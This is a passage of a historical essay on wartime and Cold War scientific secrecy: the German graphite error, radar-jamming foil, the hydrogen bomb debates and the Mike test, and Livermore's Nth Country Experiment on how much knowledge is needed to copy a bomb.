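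The discoveries these physicists were hiding differed a good deal in how easily others could repeat them. By February 1940, according to Weart, groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all concluded that a reactor would work given a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Two physicists at the Ukrainian Institute of Physics and Technology had even proposed a bomb, which the Soviet Academy's Radium Institute (1940) reviewed that April. But Weart credits only the American group with finding that carbon was a suitable moderator. The general idea was easier to reach than details like this, which took particular materials, equipment and luck.

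### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The carbon measurement is the best-known example of a secret that may have changed the war. In Weart's account, Anderson and Fermi found in spring 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists, who never saw the result, wrongly concluded the opposite and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes Germany's decision to drop graphite, a form of carbon, to a measuring error, and adds that the heavy water came from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos kept disrupting the supply.

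*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the measurements in the German reports. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, a notional target area for each nucleus, given here in millibarns (thousandths of a barn). In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured 9.2 millibarns in the best graphite that the Siemens works could supply. After subtracting the share they attributed to impurities, they got 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that no chain reaction was possible above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that carbon would not work.

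The correct figure for carbon under these conditions is about 3.15, so Bothe's was wrong, though it was much closer to the true figure for German graphite. With modern constants, his experiment gives 7.7 for the Siemens graphite, and a computer simulation that includes the graphite's boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, gives almost exactly the same result. The impurities in the Siemens graphite absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 for the American graphites after similar correction. Fermi's result of 3.0 for carbon was nearly right, but Park and colleagues think he got it "almost certainly by mistake". When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

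Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, so German physicists did not need Fermi to tell them about it. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged the impurity but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry badly needed whatever coke Germany had. The Americans solved the same problem with an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania and a wartime priority so high that the government took over the largest manufacturer's production.

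Secrecy therefore did leave Germany with a wrong measurement, but the measurement probably didn't stop Germany from building a reactor. Some doubt remains, because the shortages were worse in 1942 than in 1940, when Fermi would have published his figure. The figure would have confirmed Werner Heisenberg's 1939 prediction of 3.0, and might have started the search for boron earlier. In 1947 a Siemens manager claimed that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons.

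The secrecy also misled people it was not aimed at. Joliot's colleagues, who escaped to England in 1940, were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them. Soviet physicists did not take carbon seriously at first either. Weart thinks knowing the American figure could have changed the direction of all their research.

### How the silence gave the project away

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, is supposed to have detected the American project from what was missing in the journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across recent foreign issues in 1942, saw that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished, and concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to do the same. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, gives a slightly different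 version, quoting Igor Golovin, an associate of the physicist Igor Kurchatov, through a book by Herbert York. Golovin pointed to the "complete lack of any American response" to Flerov's own discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Both versions are second-hand and date from long after the war, so the story is plausible but not well established.

Flerov inferred a secret American project from the absence of fission papers in the journals, and his reasoning was sound. Suppose he put the chance of a project at 20%, and expected the papers to stop with a probability of 90% if there was a project and 10% if there was none, since physicists might have gone off to other war work. Their absence would then raise the probability of a project to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. In a field where papers had a 50% chance of stopping even without a secret project, the same observation would raise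 it only to 31%. Fission had been such a busy field that the lack of papers was conspicuous.

Secrecy is therefore harder to notice if it starts before a subject becomes popular, as Szilard wanted in 1935, or if researchers keep publishing harmless papers. Breit's committee allowed some of these. Even when outsiders infer a secret project from the lack of papers, they learn only that somebody thinks the work is worth hiding, and that person may be wrong about whether it will succeed.

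Szilard drew a similar conclusion about Germany. In April 1940 he told Joliot of reports that Germany was blocking publications on uranium and doing the research in secret, and asked whether this changed Joliot's mind about publishing.

If Flerov did write his letter in 1942, he was not the Kremlin's first source. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already urged military work on atomic energy, citing recent papers, mostly from foreign journals. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, Soviet spies reported the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion that June. Until then, Moscow had assumed that such a weapon was far off. The absence of papers from the journals at most added to what the spies had reported.

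### The Franck Report and the Soviet response to Hiroshima

In June 1945 the American government could still withhold the most persuasive evidence that an atomic bomb worked, which was an explosion. The Chicago committee behind the Franck Report, which included Szilard and Seaborg, opposed a surprise attack on Japan. It argued that using the bomb without an international agreement would set off an arms race and make an agreement harder to reach, because other governments would distrust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning.

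The committee's advice to delay the first use if no agreement was possible depended on rivals having to guess, but the Soviet Union, the most important rival, was guessing less than the committee's members supposed. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, says a small Soviet bomb programme began in late 1942 or early 1943, after prompting from scientists and spies. *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)*, written in October 1944, assured Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief whom Stalin had put in charge of the programme, that Merkulov's agents were still collecting details of uranium work abroad.

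But the programme stayed small. In September 1944 Kurchatov, its scientific director, had to plead with Beria for more support. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership set up a special committee under Beria with sweeping powers over the project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

This sequence suggests that an explosion can change a government's spending even if its scientists are already convinced. But besides proving that the bomb worked, Hiroshima showed what it did to a city and that the United States was willing to use it. The end of the war also freed people and factories for other work. Even a Soviet government that had no doubt that a bomb was feasible would therefore have had good reasons to spend more that August.

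Following the committee's advice would probably have caused some delay, though less than the committee hoped for. Soviet agents might well have reported the July test in New Mexico, but their reports would have been easier to doubt than the destruction of a city. The American government accepted that the bomb's feasibility was no longer secret. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, which, according to Bernstein, conveyed how hard it was to produce the bomb's materials but left out implosion, the method of crushing a plutonium core to set it off.

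### Radar-jamming foil

Almost anyone can copy a strip of foil, whereas a bomb programme needs factories. A metallised strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its signal well, so a cloud of strips fills the operator's screen with false echoes. The British called the strips Window and the Germans called them Düppel. O'Dell recounts in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that each side knew about the method but held it back for fear that the other would copy it. Using the foil would have scattered working samples over enemy territory.

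During the wait, British engineers modified their own radars to limit the effect of foil, and Churchill approved its use once they had done so. In Germany, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, was so alarmed by the results of German trials in 1942 that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked to Britain. In some accounts, he also ordered the reports destroyed, but O'Dell mentions only the ban.

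On the night of 24–25 July 1943, 746 British bombers flying to Hamburg released 92 million strips, which produced radar echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. German searchlights wandered, and controllers lost track of their fighters. The British lost 1.5% of the bombers, or about 11. They had lost 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg a year earlier, in similar weather. At that rate, they would have lost about 54. The raids that began that night killed tens of thousands of people in the city.

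The advantage faded quickly:

| Raid | British losses |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942, without foil | 7.2% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943, first use | 1.5% |
| The next three Hamburg raids, within ten days | 2.2%, 3.6%, 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August | 7% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3–4 September | 6.3% |

The Berlin figures come from the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight than Hamburg, so the rise overstates the German recovery. But German controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to a single bomber. Instead, they broadcast a running commentary on the whole bomber stream, whose route the foil revealed, and pilots found their targets by eye. By early 1944 most German night fighters also had a new radar on a frequency the foil did not affect. Radar-guided guns never adapted as well as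 the fighters did. When strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers one night in March 1944, the guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

Arthur Harris, who commanded the British bombers, thought the delay was a mistake. In his 1947 memoir, excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, he wrote that using foil in the first months of 1943 would have saved hundreds of aircraft and thousands of lives. He was not neutral, since he had pressed for its use for months. If German controllers had adapted as quickly that spring as they did in August, much of the saving would have ended within weeks, though the protection against guns would also have started earlier. The delay gave Britain time to prepare its own radars while it still feared German bombers.

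Germany gained very little from waiting, because the enemy already knew the secret that Göring's ban was meant to protect. The ban also lost German engineers a year in which they could have worked on a defence.

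## The hydrogen bomb: the proposal not to demonstrate it

In 1949 there was no proof that a hydrogen bomb would work, and the American government had to decide whether to seek it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August. Several American physicists and politicians responded by calling for the fastest possible development of "the Super", a bomb that would get most of its energy from fusing nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, would provide the heat to start the reaction.

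The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee, and Enrico Fermi was a member. On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against the project.

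### What the advisers wanted to leave untested

The committee thought "no experimental approach short of actual test" would add much to anyone's confidence in a design. Even with more calculation, physicists would not know whether the bomb worked until they had built and detonated its essential parts. They might need many tests to find a workable model or establish that there wasn't one. Even so, the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

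Some critics later suggested that Oppenheimer had exaggerated the technical difficulties to support a moral objection. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, rejects this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He writes that the forecast could hardly have been more positive given what anyone knew in 1949.

The moral objection was to the size of the explosion. Once designers had solved ignition, they could make it as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The committee expected a bomb that an aircraft could carry to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles.

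Six of the eight members present signed an annex recommending that the United States never produce such a bomb. They also thought people everywhere would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion changed. The second statement is not quite consistent with the first, because it only postpones the demonstration of a weapon that the first rules out permanently.

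All eight members of the committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. The statement would name deuterium as the main source of energy, describe the destruction, explain that nobody could explore the weapon without building and firing it, and express the American wish not to do so. It would leave out how to ignite the fuel, including the role of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. The committee was prepared in 1949 to leave everyone, including the Americans, uncertain whether the bomb would work. The Franck Report had instead proposed to keep other countries guessing about a bomb the Americans were about to test.

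The public statement would probably have told Soviet physicists little. In a 1982 article on the decision in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, writes that Soviet scientists already knew a hydrogen bomb might be possible. He says they had learned this from their own work, from occasional American public remarks, and from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos.

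The committee still wanted some fusion research to continue. It strongly supported the "booster", an atomic bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel, which Los Alamos planned to test in 1951. York thinks this work would very probably have led eventually to the ideas behind the very large bombs, so the committee's advice would have slowed American designers without preventing them from reaching those ideas.

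*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of these scientists had changed their minds about the Super before, some more than once. Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, who wrote the majority's annex, had supported work on it from early 1947 until September 1949. Fermi endorsed it during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by early 1947 and opposed it in October 1949. This weakens any reading of the annex as settled doctrine about dangerous demonstrations. The members were reacting to a proposed crash programme in the weeks after the Soviet test. Edward Teller, the Super's most consistent advocate, had told Fermi in 1945 that if the bomb was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years.

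### A pledge that others could check

Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to say publicly that it was wrong to begin developing it, while inviting other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop or build one. They thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect another country's test, even without inspectors. If another country built or used the bomb, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

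The pledge relied on the fact that only a test could show whether a design worked. A government that broke its word could calculate and build in secret, but it would have to set off an enormous explosion before it could rely on the weapon. American instruments had just detected the first Soviet atomic test, so detection was already practical. A cheat could still have kept an untested bomb, but that would have been a poor basis for starting a war. It could also have prepared in secret and then tested several designs in quick succession, but it would still have needed more time to produce the weapon in quantity.

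The majority said less about how American restraint would influence anyone else. It hoped to set limits on war "by example", but according to Bundy, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting the Soviet Union to follow. Their better argument did not depend on Soviet restraint. They thought an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from making its own, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs.

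### The case for finding out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the American armed forces, replied on 23 November that there was "an imperative necessity of determining the feasibility" of a thermonuclear explosion. They needed the answer to plan defences, prepare for retaliation and direct research. A drawback of never running a demonstration is that a government doesn't know whether the weapon is possible, and so whether to prepare for an enemy who has it.

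The chiefs considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They also argued that an American decision to abstain would not stop others. They thought it should be possible to keep any finding about feasibility secret, which was optimistic given the size of the explosion.

Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, had started the formal discussion with a memorandum to his colleagues. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, agreed with the advisers that the odds of success were better than even, but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought development might take only about two years, and that a Soviet effort begun some years earlier could be well advanced. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to give up the weapon on moral grounds. He added that a scientific panel including some of the same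 advisers had recommended thermonuclear research in June 1945.

Strauss opposed publicly renouncing the hydrogen bomb, even if work on it did not go ahead at once. He argued that the Kremlin would not believe the renunciation, and that if the United States later changed its mind at a tense moment, the reversal might look like a statement of hostile intent. A quiet decision to abstain would avoid the second problem. But Strauss was arguing against one country giving up the weapon alone, and his reasons have less force against a mutual pledge that either side could check.

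Truman never considered such a pledge. The commissioners split three to two against the Super, and Truman referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Their final meeting with him, on 31 January 1950, lasted seven minutes. According to an account Bundy quotes, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he concluded that the United States had no choice. He announced the decision that day, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

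Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly among his options but had too few of them. No record shows that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their proposal, which was close to what was later called a test ban. Bundy blames this partly on secrecy. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, never learned how many atomic bombs his country had. When a senator mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, officials hoped nobody would notice, and no follow-up story appeared for nearly three weeks. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could force a decision on him. Keeping the question itself secret deprived the government of advice it needed.

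According to York, the United States and the Soviet Union both began high-priority hydrogen bomb programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. Neither had seen a hydrogen bomb demonstrated. As with the American atomic bomb during the war, fear that a rival would succeed was enough to secure funding. Withholding a demonstration could therefore have had only a limited effect.

### The failure of the first design

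The design the Americans had in mind in January 1950 did not work. Within months of Truman's decision, new calculations showed that ignition would take far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Making that tritium would have used reactor capacity that could have produced plutonium for many atomic bombs. Even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than the reaction could replace it. Much of the evidence for this comes from a secret history that Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, wrote in May 1952. Hirsch and Mathews obtained a partly declassified copy and used it in *The H-Bomb* (1990).

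In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach that relied on strongly compressing the fuel. Bethe thought the discovery owed a good deal to luck. He wrote that the earlier calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up on thermonuclear weapons.

Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, so he could only have told the Soviet Union about the design that failed. Bethe thought the Soviets would have wasted effort if they had followed Fuchs's information. A successful test would be much more useful to a rival, because it would show that some design worked, even if the rival did not know which.

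Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* that Bethe opposed the crash programme and at first refused to work on it. He later joined, initially hoping to prove that nobody could make the weapon. Convincing evidence of that might also have discouraged other countries from trying to build it. For about a year, the calculations seemed to be moving towards that conclusion, but they ruled out only one design.

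### The attempt to postpone the first test

Los Alamos planned to test the new approach at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific, on 1 November 1952. The device, code-named Mike, was only a proof of concept. It weighed about 80 tons and used liquid deuterium, which is hard to handle, so no air force could have used it as a bomb.

That spring the State Department brought together a panel on disarmament whose members included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military science during the war. The Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Bush suggesting, on 6 May, that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Americans could then find out, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviet government kept its word. Bush stressed that this was only an example of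 the kind of arrangement that might work.

John Ferguson, a State Department official, was doubtful. The United States was insisting in its wider disarmament proposals that countries disclose their weapons and let others verify the figures, and an agreement without inspectors might lead people to think inspection was unnecessary. Those present still agreed that Bush's idea deserved careful study. They also discussed recruiting Bundy as the panel's executive secretary, so he was not a complete outsider when he later sympathized with a test ban.

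Bush then pressed Acheson for a postponement. He explained his reasons in 1954, at the hearings that ended Oppenheimer's access to secret work. Oppenheimer's wish to delay Mike was one of the charges against him there. According to Hirsch and Mathews, Bush testified that the test had ended the chance of the only agreement with Russia he thought possible, a promise to make no more tests. He called this "self-policing", because everyone would know at once if either side broke it.

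The pledge had to come before the Mike test, when each country would have been giving up a weapon that might not work. Afterwards, the United States would have known that the weapon worked, and the Soviet Union would have had to accept a permanent disadvantage or break the agreement to catch up. But by 1952 the project had so much technical and political momentum that Acheson would not try to stop it. According to Bundy, nobody ever asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement.

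Bush and Oppenheimer also worried that the test would help Soviet designers. Bush was sure of this because he had led the panel that reviewed American analyses of the first Soviet atomic explosion. The debris had shown what type of bomb it was and a good deal about how the Russians had made it.

Bethe wanted a delay for a different reason. The test was planned for three days before a presidential election. In a letter of 9 September, he warned Gordon Dean, by then the commission's chairman, that politicians might use a successful test in the campaign. Voters might believe that the bomb had made the country invincible and that it could now risk a major war, and officials could not correct them properly because the best arguments were classified. He also feared that careless remarks would frighten Western Europeans into neutrality. He would have been content with a test on 15 November. Wellerstein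 writes that by this time Bethe considered the hydrogen bomb inevitable because it appeared workable.

Bethe did not expect the test to stay secret, whenever it was held. People might see the explosion from Kwajalein, another Pacific atoll, and instruments elsewhere might register the fallout or the shock. The test went ahead on 1 November and released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times as much as the first atomic bombs. Newspapers began reporting it on 7 November.

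### What rivals could learn from the fallout

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters traces of the device over a wide area, where other countries can collect them. When the fuel of a hydrogen bomb is highly compressed, it produces an extremely dense burst of neutrons. Heavy atoms such as uranium absorb many of these neutrons in quick succession and turn into unusual isotopes and heavier elements. An analyst who measures the proportions of these isotopes and elements can infer that the neutrons were far denser than the old design would allow, and therefore that the designers had found a way to compress the fuel.

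A competent team could learn from the fallout that a better approach existed and which physical effect to think about, but not how it had been done. The fallout would therefore be more useful than knowing only that such a bomb was possible. Mike's debris contained two previously unknown elements, einsteinium and fermium. American scientists later published analyses of the debris in ordinary journals, which surprised Hirsch and Mathews.

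Hirsch and Mathews argue that Mike may have given the Soviet Union the essential secret, and they show convincingly that this was possible. American scientists had learned a lot from Soviet debris in 1949, and in 1953 a committee under Bethe established from fallout that the Soviet test that August was not a true hydrogen bomb. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews in interviews that Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, could easily have drawn the right conclusion from Mike. The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb came three years after Mike, in November 1955. Bethe said this was about how long he would have expected Soviet designers to take if they had worked from the debris, but he couldn't prove that they had.

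Their best example of a country learning from fallout is Britain. The United States regularly gave British scientists samples from Soviet tests because it wanted their opinion. Bethe recalled British scientists telling him in 1960 that debris from the 1955 Soviet test had given them the idea of compression. If his memory was right, the United States helped Britain learn the secret by sharing that debris. Bethe was well placed to hear this, but the claim rests on his memory of a conversation almost thirty years earlier.

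The evidence on the Soviet side is weaker. York notes that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, was known to be interested in the fallout from American tests. But a three-year interval is as consistent with independent discovery as with copying, and Hirsch and Mathews acknowledge that they do not know whether Soviet scientists used the information.

News of Mike could also have helped Soviet designers, even if they analysed no debris. The size of the explosion showed that somebody had found a much better method than the one they tested in August 1953, which released only as much energy as a few hundred thousand tons of TNT.

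France and China show how uncertain the value of this knowledge was. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that France took much longer than China to build a hydrogen bomb, although France had been well ahead in atomic bombs. He could not explain how China had done it so fast. The Americans gave France no debris, and at first the French collected their own samples only from the ground. French designers had known since the 1950s that hydrogen bombs worked, but that was not enough for them to build one quickly. Differences in money, priorities and talent could account for much of the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much fallout in particular helped.

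### York's alternative history

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers. In both of his main scenarios, the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union ignores this restraint. In August 1953, Soviet designers test the same intermediate bomb they tested in reality. American scientists detect the fusion reactions in it, and their government starts a crash programme.

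York expected that programme to produce an explosion like Mike's between September 1955 and April 1956. That would be 25 to 32 months after the Soviet test, slightly quicker than the 33 months that separated Truman's decision from Mike. His scenarios differ over when the Soviet Union tests a bomb of the same kind:

| | What happened | York's "most probable" alternative | York's "worst plausible" alternative |
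|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet test involving fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Who is ahead | United States, by three years | United States, by roughly one to three years | Anything from the United States by two months to the Soviet Union by five |

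In either scenario, the world's first superbomb would have arrived about three years later than it did. York did not think a Soviet lead of a few months would have mattered, because going from a prototype to a large number of weapons usually takes several years, and the United States had more production capacity. It would also have had the 500-kiloton atomic bomb that it actually tested in the same month as Mike. Bethe had originally proposed this bomb as a substitute for the Super, and it was probably more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953.

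York's worst case is more secure on the Soviet side because it assumes that Soviet designers would have finished as early as they really did, even without Mike to encourage or inform them. His most probable case assumes that they would have taken two or three years longer without Mike, which he inferred from the general pace of the two programmes. If they learned nothing from Mike's fallout, that delay would have to come from the loss of encouragement alone, which may have slowed them by less than York allowed.

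The American dates are less certain than York suggested. He argued that designers starting in 1953 would have had faster computers, more theory, and results from the booster test. But the 1951 breakthrough drew on preparations for another experiment, code-named George, which Los Alamos had added in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. According to Bethe, the designers chose the mechanism that made George so useful largely by accident. If the government had followed the committee's advice, George might never have taken place, and the Americans could have needed much longer than 32 months.

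If American designers had still been stuck in November 1955, they could have learned from the Soviet debris, as Bethe believed the British did. He thought three years was a reasonable time for this, so the United States would have had its own superbomb in about late 1958. Until then, its security would have depended on its atomic bombs. It had many, and York and the committee both considered them sufficient, but a three-year Soviet lead is a much bigger risk than a five-month one.

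Strauss later claimed that the United States would not have had time to catch up if it had waited for the Soviet test. But he treated the Soviet bomb of August 1953 as the equal of Mike, which it was not. Bundy finds York's technical argument against Strauss persuasive, but thinks it fails politically. Any president who had publicly given up the weapon would have suffered terrible damage when the Soviet Union appeared to have built it. He would have had to persuade voters that the Soviet bomb was not the kind his advisers had warned about, and that an ordinary atomic bomb could match it.

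York thought the risk worth taking because the delay might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power. Both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, and they might have agreed to stop before either country had a superbomb. York thought the chance of this was much less than even. Such an agreement would also have required Eisenhower to hold back after August 1953, when the Americans start a crash programme in York's own scenarios.

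## Experiments on how much knowledge is needed to copy

France's slow progress towards a hydrogen bomb suggests that, to build a weapon, a country needs much more than the knowledge that it works. In spring 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began testing how far a few young physicists could get with that knowledge and access to a library.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By then four countries had nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about the unknown "Nth" country that might come next. Livermore hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and had no experience of weapons. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that has obtained many of the records, the team had to design a bomb that a small nation could build in small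 numbers and that would produce a "militarily significant" explosion.

The participants could use only published sources and unclassified computing and technical help. A committee at the laboratory followed their work but communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the final report, explained that this prevented leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". When the participants wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). A real Nth country would have to do its own experiments, and would get some of them wrong.

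Livermore expected the project to last one year, but it lasted three and took about "three man years" of work. The physicists chose the harder of the two bomb designs of 1945, partly because it was more interesting, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test.

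In their report, they compared themselves with the wartime designers at Los Alamos, who had more people, more experience and some of the best physicists in the world, but did not know whether a bomb was possible. Their own advantages were "knowing that a bomb could be built" and having the large technical literature published since 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had made much the same point to Congress in 1945. He testified that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and that the world's scientists learned more from this than they could from anything else (quoted in Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*).

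The experiment cannot show how much it helped the designers to know that a bomb was possible. Livermore would have needed a second team that doubted this, and nobody could recruit one after Hiroshima. The new literature may have helped more than that knowledge did. Dobson later said that it greatly reduced the number of preliminary experiments a designer would need. Much of it came from American and Soviet programmes to promote civilian nuclear power, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

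The judges disagreed about the result. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with computer programs that the young physicists did not have. They got different figures and thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. But after the last briefing, Frank told Dobson and Selden that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

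Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, calls that phrase fairly empty, since it could mean one kiloton or ten. He found no sign in the summary report that anyone but the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. Records released since then weaken his second point. Frank told officials at the classified briefings that the experiment was a success, and a State Department notice called the design workable. But Frank worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and the calculations that would settle the question are still secret. The design would probably have exploded, but outsiders can't judge with how much force.

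Even a perfect design on paper would have left most of the work undone. The report estimated that a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Nobody in the experiment had to produce the material, shape it, or assemble a device without an accident. The result is also weak evidence about what less able people could do. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test, and Oppenheimer's committee had taken the same view in 1949.

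The experiment was itself a proof of concept, since it suggested that public sources were enough to design a bomb. The government let Frank say openly that the physicists had used nothing secret and had succeeded, which released what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. It withheld the data hazard by classifying everything else, including their bibliography, which would have saved an imitator a long search.

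### Whether the skill to build a bomb can be lost

Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) later applied this difficulty to disarmament in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge, so if design stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an "important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A government that wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the technology, even if it still had the drawings.

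The evidence reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) starts with how badly the first designers underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought making a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. In 1942 Oppenheimer wrote that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering, metallurgy and explosives. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that Oppenheimer was nearly right about the theory, at least for later designers. But Dobson and his colleagues didn't have to do the work that occupied most of the Los Alamos technical staff.

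American designers told the sociologists that a recruit needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook and found the subject "too dynamic". This testimony may be partly self-serving, because most of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that people learn design through testing is an argument against a ban. But the minority who favoured one did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

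The later national programmes are a better check, because all of them began after Hiroshima had settled the question of feasibility. If feasibility knowledge and public physics were enough, they should have been quicker than the Manhattan Project. None of those with known dates was:

| Country | Work began | First bomb tested or built | Years | What its designers had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
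| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description and diagram from Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design help |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Scraps of Soviet data |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

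The Soviet and British programmes are the most informative, because both tried to copy the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, first asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work. In Britain, former members of the Los Alamos team wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American effort. But none of them knew, for example, how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. In 1944 British officials planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master it.

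These durations reflect more than the difficulty of copying. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and each had its own budget and sense of urgency. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a long, admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs besides the will, including processing plants, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Trouble with any item on the list could have caused the delays in the table. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and decline to estimate how many years the design work alone takes.

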